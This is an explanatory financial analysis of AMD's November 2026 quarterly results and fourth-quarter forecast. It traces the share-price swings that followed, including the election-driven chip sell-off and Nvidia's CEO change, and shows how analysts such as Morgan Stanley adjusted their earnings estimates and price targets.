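# How investors and analysts reacted to AMD's November 2026 results and $17 billion forecast

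## What AMD reported and what investors had expected

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs computer chips for data centers, personal computers, game consoles and industrial equipment. On Tuesday 3 November 2026, after the US stock market closed, it reported revenue of $13.38 billion for its third quarter, which ended on 26 September. This was its highest quarterly revenue to date. It forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, more than analysts had expected and more than its rival Intel forecast for the same period. AMD has never outsold Intel in a quarter (Dina 2026, *AMD earnings*).

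Shares of companies tied to AI had been falling for days before AMD's report, because investors doubted that the largest technology companies would earn back what they were spending on chips and data centers. AMD increasingly depends on that spending. Wednesday 4 November was the first full trading session in which investors could act on the report, and they were also assessing the results of the US midterm elections that day.

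### What AMD sells

Data Center, the largest of AMD's three business segments, sells two main kinds of chip. Server CPUs, sold as EPYC, are the general-purpose processors in data-center computers. AI accelerators, sold as Instinct, are chips for training and running AI models. They descend from graphics processors, and the industry still calls them GPUs. In 2026 AMD began to ship Helios, its first complete rack of accelerators and server CPUs, which customers buy as one system. Helios combines the MI455X, the newest Instinct chip, with a new generation of EPYC processors code-named Venice.

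The Client and Gaming segment sells Ryzen processors for PCs, Radeon graphics cards, and "semi-custom" chips that AMD designs for particular game consoles. Embedded, the smallest segment, supplies chips for cars, aircraft, communications networks, and factories.

Data Center revenue rose 97% from a year earlier to $8.546 billion in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of AMD's accounts. Client and Gaming revenue fell 8% to $3.722 billion, while Embedded revenue rose 29% to $1.109 billion. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Data Center now makes up 64% of revenue, up from 47% a year earlier. Its share of profit is larger, at $2.9 billion, or about 74%, of the three segments' combined operating profit of $3.9 billion.

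### Guidance, consensus and surprise

Each quarter AMD publishes guidance, a forecast of its coming results. Analysts at banks and research firms combine this with what they know about AMD's customers, suppliers and competitors to make their own forecasts. Data companies such as LSEG, FactSet and Bloomberg average the analysts' forecasts into consensus estimates, which differ slightly from one data company to another.

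A share's price already reflects the profits that investors expect the company to make, so growth they foresaw gives them no new reason to buy. AMD's revenue rose by 45% from the $9.2 billion that AMD (2025) had reported for the third quarter of the previous year. Analysts had expected a rise of 41%, as Richmond (2026) noted in *Live* a few hours before the release, so only about four percentage points of the growth were new to investors.

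Guidance often moves a share price more than the results released with it, because the results cover only one quarter's profit. A higher forecast for the next quarter may lead analysts to raise their estimates for every quarter after it.

The consensus is an imperfect measure of what investors expect. It can hide wide disagreement. Richmond found forecasts of AMD's 2027 earnings ranging from $9.60 to $23.66 a share. Analysts also revise their forecasts only occasionally, while share prices change by the second. After Intel's weak forecast on 29 October, some investors probably feared a worse report from AMD than the published averages implied, so the results would have surprised them more than a comparison with the consensus shows.

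Analysts mostly forecast adjusted earnings, which leave out certain accounting items. AMD earned $2.09 a share on that basis and $1.46 under US accounting rules. One of the items left out is the change in value of warrants that AMD has granted to large customers, which give them the right to buy its shares at a fixed price once stated conditions are met. *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of AMD's call with analysts from 东方财富网, explained that these changes affect the official profit even though no cash changes hands.

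### The results against the estimates

The reported figures and LSEG averages below come from Reuters' *AMD forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates as data-center growth accelerates* (2026). The last column shows the difference as a percentage of the estimate, or in percentage points for the margin.

| Measure | LSEG estimate | AMD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $13.09 billion | $13.38 billion | +2.2% |
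| Third-quarter adjusted earnings per share | $1.95 | $2.09 | +7.2% |
| Data Center revenue | $8.20 billion | $8.55 billion | +4.3% |
| Client and Gaming revenue | $3.79 billion | $3.72 billion | −1.8% |
| Fourth-quarter revenue (guidance) | $16.23 billion | about $17 billion | +4.7% |
| Fourth-quarter adjusted gross margin (guidance) | 55.27% | about 55% | −0.27 points |

Data Center accounted for all of the third-quarter revenue surprise. Its revenue was $350 million above the estimate and Client and Gaming revenue was $70 million below, which leaves about $10 million for Embedded. Earnings beat the estimate by a wider margin than revenue did. A likely reason is that many of AMD's costs, such as engineers' salaries, do not rise with each extra chip it sells.

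AMD's third-quarter revenue beat analysts' average estimate by 2.2%. The company had forecast $13 billion, give or take $300 million (Jadeja, 2026, *AMD Fell 16% in a Month Before Earnings*), and revenue passed the top of that range by $77 million. Analysts' average estimate was already a little above the middle of the range. AMD had also beaten estimates in the second quarter, with adjusted earnings of $1.66 a share against a consensus of $1.61. Investors therefore had some reason to expect a modest beat, and would have learned fairly little from the third-quarter figure alone.

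Before the report, analysts expected AMD's Client and Gaming segment to bring in a little over $3.06 billion from PC chips and $655 million from gaming, according to 财联社's *撞上中期选举投票日，AMD周二盘后财报需要关注哪些风险？* (2026), a preview by a Chinese financial news agency. AMD reported $2.949 billion and $773 million, so PC chips fell nearly 4% short while gaming came in 18% above the forecast. Gaming revenue still dropped by 40% from a year earlier, but analysts had expected a 49% drop because a shortage of memory and storage chips had pushed up prices and put customers off. On these estimates, the segment's total revenue was almost exactly what analysts had expected, so whether it "missed" depends on whose compilation of estimates is used.

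The source of the estimates matters less for the other measures. Using the Chinese preview's earnings estimate of $1.97 a share reduces the surprise from 7.2% to 6.1%. MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026) reported that FactSet's average estimate for fourth-quarter revenue was $16.3 billion, which AMD's guidance exceeded by 4.3% rather than 4.7%.

Year-over-year growth had slowed a little. In the second quarter, when AMD (2026) reported revenue of $11.5 billion, total revenue had risen by 50% and Data Center revenue by 107%, compared with 45% and 97% in the third. But Data Center revenue rose by 27% between the second quarter and the third, and Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, told analysts that this quarter-over-quarter growth rate had increased in every quarter of 2026. Investors who care about where the business is heading tend to watch the quarterly pace, and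 the fourth-quarter forecast implied that it would continue.

### The $17 billion forecast

AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, or between $16.49 billion and $17.51 billion. Even the low end of that range is above the $16.23 billion that analysts had expected on average before the report.

A little under two fifths of the $770 million gap carried over from the third quarter, when AMD's revenue was $290 million higher than analysts had expected. The rest came from steeper forecast growth. Analysts had expected revenue to rise by $3.14 billion, or 24%, from $13.09 billion to $16.23 billion, while AMD forecast an increase of $3.62 billion, or 27%. The steeper growth is more informative than the higher starting point because it concerns the new products. Su attributed the expected acceleration to rising production of Helios and Venice, and AMD expected its AI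 accelerators to bring in more revenue than its server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

The one weak number in the forecast was adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, excluding certain accounting items. AMD expected about 55%, down from 56% in the third quarter. Analysts had already allowed for most of that decline, with an average estimate of 55.27%. AMD's forecast still implied a larger gross profit than analysts' estimates did, at $9.35 billion (55% of $17 billion) compared with $8.97 billion (55.27% of $16.23 billion). AMD expected operating expenses of about $3.75 billion, which would leave an adjusted operating profit of roughly $5.6 billion, up from $3.9 billion in the third quarter.

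Revenue reached a record in the third quarter, but Dina reported that free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment, fell by almost two thirds. The figures above therefore do not show whether the growth is of good quality.

### The outlook for 2027

On the call that followed the release, Su said that in 2027 "the overall company will grow greater than 80 percent". AMD expected server CPU revenue to about double and data-center AI revenue to grow faster. 郑 (2026), in *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%*, reported that AMD expected AI revenue to more than double, and that the forecast for the whole company was over twice the growth rate AMD had projected late in 2025.

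In August, AMD had already said that Data Center revenue would more than double in 2027 and that server CPU revenue would grow by over 70%. Su now said that server CPU revenue would double and that the AI business would grow faster than AMD had predicted then. She attributed the higher forecasts to customers' larger plans and to additional supply that AMD had secured. She acknowledged that demand still exceeded what AMD could deliver, so the outlook depends on the supply of wafers, memory and other components as well as on orders.

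Analysts surveyed by FactSet had expected revenue to grow about 77% in 2027, according to MarketWatch, while AMD forecast 80%. Analysts who accepted both this forecast and AMD's fourth-quarter forecast had two reasons to raise their 2027 revenue estimates. The higher growth rate alone would add only 1.7%. AMD's third-quarter result and fourth-quarter forecast also implied about $1.06 billion more revenue for 2026 than the LSEG averages had, and 80% growth would turn that into $1.9 billion more in 2027.

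AMD also expected Data Center to supply more than 80% of total revenue in 2027. If total revenue rises by 80% and PCs, gaming and embedded chips bring in a fifth of it, those businesses will earn about 36% of what all of AMD earned in 2026. They had the same share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so their revenue would stay roughly flat and Data Center would provide nearly all the growth.

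The PC market is the main reason for such modest expectations. Su said PC sales to final buyers slowed late in the quarter as memory and other components became more expensive, and that consumers are more sensitive to these price rises than companies are. In its planning, AMD assumes that PC shipments will fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. Su expected AMD to do better than the market by concentrating on business customers and expensive models, but she did not promise growth.

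### The shares before the report

AMD's share price had more than doubled during 2026, and the company was briefly worth over $1 trillion. The shares' 52-week high was $658.52 and their low was $188.22. The price then fell quickly. Jadeja put the loss for the month before the report at 16% in the headline and 19% in the text, while Richmond, writing one trading day later, put it at 23%. When a price moves by a tenth in one session, such figures depend heavily on the days chosen.

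More than half of the decline came in two sessions, when the shares fell almost 18% in total. They fell 10.88% to close at $504.80 on Friday 30 October, and another 7.52% to close at $466.84 on Monday 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026).

Two worries lay behind the selling. The first was about AI spending. 金融界's *AMD美股盘后将发第三季度财报，游戏部门收入预计降49%* (2026) reports that results from Google and Amazon in the last week of October had made investors more anxious about how much the technology giants were investing and what they would get back. Jake Behan of the fund company Direxion told MarketWatch that there was "plenty of skepticism around AI spending" in the days before AMD's report. The second worry came from Intel, whose shares fell by 28.58% on 30 October after its fourth-quarter forecast. Nvidia, the leading maker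 of AI accelerators, lost only 4.22% that day, according to StockStory's *AMD (AMD) Q3 earnings* (2026). AMD fell much further than Nvidia, perhaps because investors thought it shared some of Intel's trouble with PCs, though AMD had also risen a long way and may have had more to lose.

Analysts were more optimistic than the market. An analyst's price target is the share price the analyst expects, usually in 12 months, and it normally comes with a rating such as buy, outperform or equal weight. Jadeja gave the average target as $640.21, far above any price the shares reached that week. Jadeja's own publication, 24/7 Wall St., used a model that produced a target of $527.02 and a rating of hold.

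How expensive AMD's shares were depended on which earnings forecast an investor believed. Investors often judge this by the earnings multiple, which is the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. At the closing price on 3 November, AMD traded at about 20 times its 2027 earnings on the highest forecast that Richmond found and about 50 times on the lowest. A multiple of 20 was fairly ordinary for a company that expected to grow by 80%, but at 50, buyers were already paying for many more years of rapid growth.

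The Chinese preview of 3 November reported that analysts thought the shares might fall by more than 10% if AMD guided to a gross margin below 56% and also either confirmed the PC slowdown or delayed Helios and its new accelerators. AMD confirmed the slowdown and guided to 55%, but the shares rose in extended trading, which takes place before the market opens or after it closes and has fewer buyers and sellers than the regular session. Neither the slowdown nor the margin was much of a surprise by then, because Intel had warned about PCs five days earlier and the average analyst already expected a margin well under 56%.

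Some of the recovery came before the report. AMD gained 3.65% during the regular session on 3 November and closed at $483.90, according to the price list in StockStory's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026). Investors were buying AI stocks as a group that day, hours before AMD published its results. Nvidia rose 2.29%, Oracle nearly 6%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, 7.16%. The reaction to AMD's own news therefore starts from $483.90, because a comparison with Monday's close would include gains the report did not cause.

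## How the share price moved after the report

In after-hours trading on Tuesday 3 November, AMD's shares peaked at more than 9% above that day's close of $483.90, then slipped to roughly $518, a gain of about 7%. They ended Wednesday's regular session only 1% above that close. The shares lost 17.3% on Thursday, then rose in each of the next five sessions to 21% above their price before the report. Within two weeks they had lost all of that gain and more. On 3 December they closed at $490.43, 1.3% above their close before the report.

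AMD's closing prices on selected days were as follows.

| Date | Close | Change on the day | Change since 3 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | $483.90 | +3.7% | |
| 4 November | $488.78 | +1.0% | +1.0% |
| 5 November | $404.40 | −17.3% | −16.4% |
| 6 November | about $449 | +11.0% | −7.2% |
| 9 November | $501.72 | +11.7% | +3.7% |
| 10 November | $515.21 | +2.7% | +6.5% |
| 11 November | $552.90 | +7.3% | +14.3% |
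| 12 November | about $585 | +5.9% | +21.0% |
| 13 November | $535.83 | −8.4% | +10.7% |
| 18 November | $530.14 | | +9.6% |
| 19 November | $489.19 | −7.7% | +1.1% |
| 25 November | about $406 | | −16.1% |
| 27 November | $424.54 | +4.6% | −12.3% |
| 2 December | $457.75 | | −5.4% |
| 3 December | $490.43 | +7.1% | +1.3% |

Prices marked "about" are calculated from the next session's price and percentage change. The 9 November figure is a price quoted that day in FinancialContent's *Why AMD (AMD) stock is up today* (2026) and may differ slightly from the official close.

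News outlets disagreed about how far AMD's shares fell on 5 November. EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) reported a fall of 13.53%, which would mean a close of about $423. But Lincoln (2026), in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 17.3%*, reported a fall from $488.78 on 4 November to $404.40 on 5 November, and Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) also reported a loss of more than 17%. The 13.53% figure probably dates from earlier in the session.

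### Why the evening gain faded

About 32 million AMD shares trade in an average regular session. Fewer trade in the evening, so a modest order can move the price, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is wider. Many large funds wait until morning to trade, after reading the analysts' notes and the call transcript, so the first evening prices come mostly from people reacting to the headline figures. AMD's headline figures were better than some of the details, such as the weakening PC market, which Su didn't describe until the call.

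The 9% figure also exaggerates how much of the gain the shares later lost. A peak is the highest price anyone paid, perhaps briefly and for a few shares, so later prices are nearly always lower. The later gain of about 7% is a fairer measure of how investors reacted that evening.

Thin trading is only part of the explanation, because investors also learned the midterm election results overnight. Americans were still voting during Tuesday's session, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026), so anyone who paid $518 for an AMD share that evening did not yet know who would control Congress. By Wednesday's session the Democrats had won both chambers, and other chip shares fell although their companies had published no results. Nvidia lost 3.2% and a large fund of chip shares lost 2.8%, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*.

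### The midterm election and the sell-off

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.6% on 4 November, partly because the election result ended the uncertainty about Congress and partly because oil prices fell on hopes of an earlier end to the war with Iran. But the chip index fell 3.1% to a six-month low, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026).

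Investors linked the election to chips because it could slow data-center construction, which would reduce or delay chip orders. Many Americans object to new data centers near their homes, and the Democrats made gains in Texas and Georgia, which both have many data centers. Keith Parker, a strategist at the bank UBS, told clients that candidates for governor who favored pausing data-center construction had won in several states. Parker expected state regulation, rather than Congress, to have the biggest effect on shares. Scott Chronert of Citi Research also said that slower construction would change the prospects of suppliers.

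The split among AI companies that day supports this explanation. Microsoft rose 6.7% and Amazon 6.1%, while CoreWeave fell 9.9% and the data-center operators IREN and Hut 8 fell 11% and 23%. A slower expansion would let the largest technology companies keep more of their cash, but smaller operators and chipmakers would lose business. If investors had lost confidence in AI itself, Microsoft and Amazon would probably have fallen too. AMD gained 1% even though investors were selling most other suppliers that day.

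On 5 November the selling spread to nearly all AI-related stocks. The chip index fell 12%, its largest loss since 2020, and the S&P 500 fell 4.35%, according to *纳指收盘大跌5.5% AI产业链遭重挫* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻. Investors traded almost 70 million AMD shares, more than twice the usual number.

Most reports, including *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026), again named the election as the main cause. But investors had already known the result for a whole session, in which the S&P 500 rose, so the result alone does not explain why the much larger fall came a day later.

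Part of the reason may be that investors needed time to estimate the damage. UBS analysts calculated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data-center capacity they expected the US to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Worries about financing had also grown. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record, and The Korea Times' *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026) listed high borrowing costs alongside the election as a threat to construction. The two fears reinforce each other because lenders will want more interest from a company whose data center may open late or never. EconoTimes noted that press coverage had not established the election as the only cause, which seems right.

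AMD's shares fell sharply even for that day, but several other suppliers' shares fell as much. Micron, which makes memory chips, also fell more than 17%, Marvell more than 16% and the storage company SanDisk more than 22%. Nvidia fell 9% and Intel 10%. AMD expected Data Center to provide nearly all of its growth in 2027, so limits on construction directly threatened its forecast. Intel depends more on PCs, and its shares had already fallen by more than a quarter the week before.

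### Separating AMD's news from the sector's

An event study is the usual way to estimate how far a piece of news moved a share. It compares the share's return, meaning its percentage change in price, with the return that the share would probably have had without the news. The simplest version assumes that AMD would otherwise have moved exactly with the chip index:

effect of AMD's news = AMD's return − the index's return

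The index fell 3.13% on 4 November, from the previous day's close of 10,600.40 to 10,268.65. AMD rose 1.01% that day, so subtracting the index's change gives an estimated effect of +4.1 percentage points, or about $20 a share. The same calculation for 5 November gives −5 points, so by this method AMD's shares had lost their lead over the sector within two days of the report.

The assumption of equal movement suits AMD badly. Some shares regularly rise more than their index on good days and fall more on bad ones. Investors call the typical multiple beta: a share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 4% when the index falls 2%. The formula then becomes:

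effect of AMD's news = AMD's return − beta × the index's return

The last three columns of the table below give the estimated effect, in percentage points, for the first three sessions at three values of beta. The returns for 6 November come from 中金在线's *全球市场* (2026), a Chinese market summary that reported gains of just over 11% for AMD and over 4% for the index.

| Date | AMD | Chip index | Beta of 1 | Beta of 1.5 | Beta of 2 |
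|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | +1.0% | −3.1% | +4 | +6 | +7 |
| 5 November | −17.3% | −12% | −5 | +1 | +7 |
| 6 November | +11% | +4% | +7 | +5 | +3 |

The estimate for 4 November is positive at every beta, so it is fairly safe to conclude that AMD's report helped its shares that day. The estimate for 5 November, when the shares fell 17%, goes from negative to positive as beta rises. With a beta of 1, AMD fell 5 percentage points more than the sector explains. With a beta of 1.5, the sector explains the whole fall, and with a beta of 2, AMD did 7 percentage points better than expected.

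On 13 November, when investors sold AI hardware companies as a group, AMD fell 8.4% and the chip index a little over 5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至1%，报9720.24点* (2026). That implies a rough beta of 1.6 for AMD. One day is weak evidence, particularly since AMD had just risen a long way and its holders had profits to take. If beta is about 1.6, though, the report's effect on the shares on 4 November was about 6 percentage points, and AMD's own news explains little of the next day's fall.

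AMD's shares fell 5.6% from $518 on Tuesday evening to $488.78 at Wednesday's close. The index's 3.13% fall accounts for all of that if AMD's beta is 1.8, and for about nine tenths of it if the beta is 1.6. Investors may therefore have thought as well of AMD's results on Wednesday afternoon as they had on Tuesday evening, but have been willing to pay less for any chip company.

The choice of index matters as much as the choice of beta. *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Jumps 7.3%* (Garza, 2026) gave AMD a beta of 2.49. Data companies usually calculate betas against a broad index such as the S&P 500. If this one was calculated that way, AMD should have gained about 4% on 4 November, when the S&P 500 rose 1.6%, and its actual gain of 1% looks disappointing. The chip index is the better comparison, and leads to the opposite conclusion about AMD's report, because the election helped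 most companies but hurt chipmakers.

Even the chip index is an imperfect benchmark. It includes AMD, so subtracting the index's movement removes a little of AMD's own. The report may also have moved the shares of AMD's rivals, customers and suppliers, and the subtraction removes any such effect from the estimate too.

A harder problem is that the two pieces of news interact. AMD assumed in its 2027 forecast that customers would have somewhere to put the chips. Doubts about data centers lower the value of that forecast, so the effects of the report and the election do not simply add up, and subtraction cannot cleanly separate them.

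AMD's share price was moving so much that a gap of a few percentage points could easily be chance. From 4 to 13 November, the shares rose or fell by an average of 8% a day. Event studies usually combine dozens or hundreds of announcements so that the effects of unrelated news roughly cancel out, which can't happen with one announcement from one company.

### The rebound and the rally to 12 November

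Chip shares recovered part of their losses on Friday 6 November. In the morning AMD was up 13% and the index 6.8%, but both gave back some of these gains before the close. AMD had regained about $45 of the $84 it lost on Thursday. In *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound*, Moadel (2026) suggested that sellers might have run out of shares to sell, and pointed to Su's remark three days earlier that AMD had more demand than supply.

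AMD beat the index by 7 points on Friday, which might look like a late reward for its results. But it had also fallen further on Thursday. Over the two days together, AMD and the index each lost about 8%. AMD therefore ended the week with roughly the same lead that it had on Wednesday: since 3 November it had lost 7% and the index about 11%. (The daily differences in the table add up to a little more, because percentages of a changing price do not add exactly.)

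The following week, AMD's shares rose 11.7% on 9 November, the day Oppenheimer upgraded them, and passed their price from before the report. By the close on 11 November, they were 37% above their closing low on 5 November. Some of this rise may have been a delayed response to the results. Investors who had sold every chip share in a panic could now reconsider a company that was forecasting faster growth. Finance researchers have also found that share prices often keep drifting for weeks in the direction of an earnings surprise.

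Such drift usually amounts to a few percent, though, and AMD's investors also had more recent news to react to. On 11 November, when the shares rose 7.3%, Garza listed the launch of AMD's Venice processors, reports that Google had chosen EPYC chips for one of its AI systems, and good results from CoreWeave that revived confidence in AI spending. AMD's plan to buy about $2.5 billion of shares in Anthropic, an AI company and AMD customer, was also in the news. The Venice launch was at least related to the forecast, since AMD expected Venice to drive its fourth-quarter results, but CoreWeave's results lifted chipmakers generally.

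On 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies*, 2026; Mills, *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*, 2026). Nvidia's shares opened about 14% lower and closed down 4.34%, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026). AMD gained nearly 6%, and Broadcom, which designs AI chips for companies such as Google, gained 5.54%. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 0.39%.

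Broadcom rose by almost the same amount on the same day, which AMD's results cannot explain. Both companies' shares very probably rose because of Nvidia, whose customers might now buy more from its competitors. Jed Ellerbroek, a fund manager at Argent, called the change a great opportunity for AMD, Broadcom and others that design AI chips. If the resignation caused all of AMD's gain beyond the Nasdaq's return, it added about 6 percentage points, or a little over $30 a share.

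AMD rose by $181 between the closes of 5 and 12 November, and $149 of that came before the resignation, so the resignation can explain less than a fifth of the rally. The earlier gain may not all have been a response to AMD's report, however, because Nvidia had already lost about 7% that week, a fall that 财联社 linked to earlier news about Huang. On 9 November Nvidia fell 5% while AMD rose almost 12%. AMD was still below its pre-report price on 6 November, so its whole gain over that price came in the next four sessions, when investors were also reassessing Nvidia.

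Comparing AMD with the chip index overstates AMD's lead, because Nvidia is a member of the index and its fall held the index down. 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至9%，报8721.36点* (2026) puts the index at 10,289.95 during trading on 13 November, down 2%, which implies a close of about 10,500 the day before. At that close, the index was about 1% below its 3 November level, while AMD was 21% higher. Adjusting for beta barely changes this 22-point gap, because the index had hardly moved overall.

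Broadcom is a better comparison for that week because, like AMD, it competes with Nvidia. Its shares rose 24% over the four sessions from 9 to 12 November, while AMD's rose 30%. If Broadcom's gain reflects the recovery in chip shares and the shift away from Nvidia, about 6 percentage points of AMD's gain came from factors specific to AMD: the delayed response to its results, Oppenheimer's upgrade, the new processors and Google's order. This estimate is rough, because Broadcom may have had news of its own and AMD's shares may be more volatile, but it suggests that the results contributed only a small part of the rally.

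### From 13 November to early December

AMD's shares fell $49 on 13 November, more than they had gained on the day of Huang's resignation. At the worst point of the morning, AMD was down more than 10%, Broadcom 6.7% and Nvidia 4.2%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块跌幅扩大* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. attributed the losses across AI hardware to a change in sentiment about AI spending, since companies with very different products had fallen.

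On 19 November the shares fell another 7.7% to $489.19, within a dollar of their close on 4 November. The fall cut AMD's market value by about $67 billion. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, offered three causes: a critical report by a short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls), sales by investors who wanted money to buy Anthropic shares, and a reversal in the wider market. In the critical report, Hunterbrook Media alleged that IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker on a US export blacklist, had continued to receive new versions of the AMD firmware that lets AMD's chips run in servers. Kaplan Fox (2026) linked the whole day's fall to this report, but it has an interest in doing so because it is a law firm looking for AMD shareholders with losses. None of the three causes concerned AMD's quarterly results.

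AMD's shares fell from $489.19 on 19 November to about $406 on 25 November. During that period, on 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares rose 31%. If AMD had gained from his departure, it should have lost from his return. But AMD would probably have dropped sharply even without his return, because the entire chip index was down 9% during trading on 24 November, according to a bulletin from 每日经济新闻. AMD's shares touched $370.40 that week, compared with a high of $594 on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026).

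AMD's shares recovered to a close of $424.54 by 27 November, according to the German market report *AMD-Aktie vorbörslich fest* (2026), and to $457.75 by 2 December. The chip index closed at 9,626.80 that day, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). Since 3 November the index had lost 9.2% and AMD 5.4%, which put AMD about 4 points ahead of the sector. The simple event study gives the same lead for the first day, but the match is probably a coincidence after a month of other news. AMD's 7.1% gain on 3 December was larger than the lead.

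## How analysts changed their estimates and price targets

Analysts raised their forecasts of AMD's profits after the report, but their price targets moved much less. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of AMD's 2027 earnings by 20% and its target by only 8%. Bank of America raised its earnings estimates and cut its target. Most analysts kept their ratings, although Oppenheimer upgraded the shares on 9 November.

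Estimates and targets can diverge because a target depends on both the earnings an analyst expects from AMD and how much the analyst thinks investors will pay for each dollar of those earnings. AMD's report gave analysts reasons to expect higher earnings, but the fall in chip shares suggested that investors would pay less for them.

### From a forecast to a price target

An analyst usually starts with revenue. For AMD, that means estimating how many server CPUs, AI accelerators and PC chips it will sell, and at what prices. The analyst then subtracts the cost of making the chips, operating expenses such as research, and tax. Dividing the remaining profit by the number of shares gives earnings per share. The last step turns earnings into a share price:

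price target = expected earnings per share × earnings multiple

Analysts choose the multiple by looking at what investors pay for similar companies and at how fast the company is growing. No single multiple is correct, so two analysts with identical earnings forecasts can publish very different targets. The multiple also depends on which year's earnings the analyst uses. AMD's expected earnings are much higher for 2028 than for 2027, so a $550 target can be 29 times expected 2027 earnings and 20 times expected 2028 earnings.

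A rating usually reflects how the analyst expects a share to perform compared with others, so a target above the current price doesn't always come with a recommendation to buy. Firms also use different words for similar ratings. "Buy", "outperform" and "overweight" are favorable, while "hold", "neutral", "equal weight", "perform" and "market perform" are middle ratings.

### Morgan Stanley's calculation

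Joseph Moore covers AMD for Morgan Stanley. All the figures below except the last row come from 金融界's *大摩上调AMD(AMD.US)目标价至550美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's note. The last row divides each target by the earnings estimate.

| Measure | Before the report | After the report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 revenue | $89.13 billion | $98.94 billion | +11% |
| 2027 adjusted earnings per share | $15.64 | $18.77 | +20% |
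| Price target | $510 | $550 | +8% |
| Target as a multiple of 2027 earnings | 32.6 | 29.3 | −10% |

Morgan Stanley raised its revenue estimate by $9.8 billion. Nearly all of the increase probably came from server CPUs, for which AMD had just raised its 2027 forecast. The bank added only $0.5 billion to its estimate for AI accelerators, which it now expects to bring in $40 billion. It became more pessimistic about PC chips because AMD's fourth-quarter forecast for them was about $400 million below the bank's.

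Fixed costs probably explain only part of why earnings rose more than revenue in Morgan Stanley's model. AMD has about 1.64 billion shares, judging by the market value and share price that Garza gave for 11 November. An extra $3.13 a share is about $5.1 billion of profit, or 52 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. AMD forecast an adjusted gross margin of 55% for the fourth quarter, which would leave only 3 cents of each extra dollar for tax and any extra engineers or sales staff. Morgan Stanley probably also assumed that AMD would earn more on the revenue already in its forecast, for example because server CPUs would make up more of it.

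If Moore had kept the multiple at 32.6, the new earnings estimate would have produced a target of $612, $62 more than Morgan Stanley published. But the bank based its target on its 2028 earnings estimate of $27.59 a share and applied a multiple of about 20. If it had also used 20 before the report, the old target of $510 would have implied 2028 earnings of $25.50 a share. The new estimate is 8% higher, which would explain the whole change in the target. In that case, Moore still expects investors to pay the same multiple for AMD's earnings, and the bank raised its estimate by more for 2027 than for 2028 because it expects AMD to earn the money sooner.

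Morgan Stanley's new target was 14% above AMD's close on 3 November, but the bank kept its equal-weight rating because AMD already traded at a higher earnings multiple than Nvidia and Broadcom. The bank also published targets of $750 for a favorable case and $300 for an unfavorable one. AMD's shares traded across about half of that range in November.

The bank had raised its target from $465 to $510 on 2 November, the day before AMD reported (Lincoln, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Expected to Rise*). So $45 of that week's $85 increase came before Moore had seen the results.

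### Comparing the estimates with AMD's outlook

AMD gave a growth rate for 2027 but no dollar figure, so EconoTimes' *AMD’s 2027 Revenue Outlook Implies Nearly $94 Billion in Sales* (2026) calculated one. AMD's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $35.166 billion, and its fourth-quarter forecast of $17 billion would bring the year's total to about $52.2 billion. Growth of 80% would bring 2027 revenue to about $94 billion.

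AMD said it would grow by more than 80%, so its outlook implies a minimum of $94 billion. Given the 3% range around the fourth-quarter forecast, that minimum could be between about $93 billion and $95 billion.

Most analysts had expected less revenue in 2027 than AMD's outlook implied. StockAnalysis's *Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) Stock Forecast & Price Targets* (2026) showed consensus estimates for that year of $89.92 billion in revenue and $16.07 in earnings per share on the afternoon of 3 November, shortly before the report. To match AMD's outlook, an analyst at the consensus had to raise the revenue estimate by at least $4 billion, or a little over 4%.

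Morgan Stanley added more than twice as much. Its new estimate of $98.94 billion requires 90% growth and is about $5 billion above AMD's minimum. The estimate is plausible if AMD can secure enough supply, because executives have good reason to publish forecasts they can beat, and AMD had just beaten its forecast for the third quarter.

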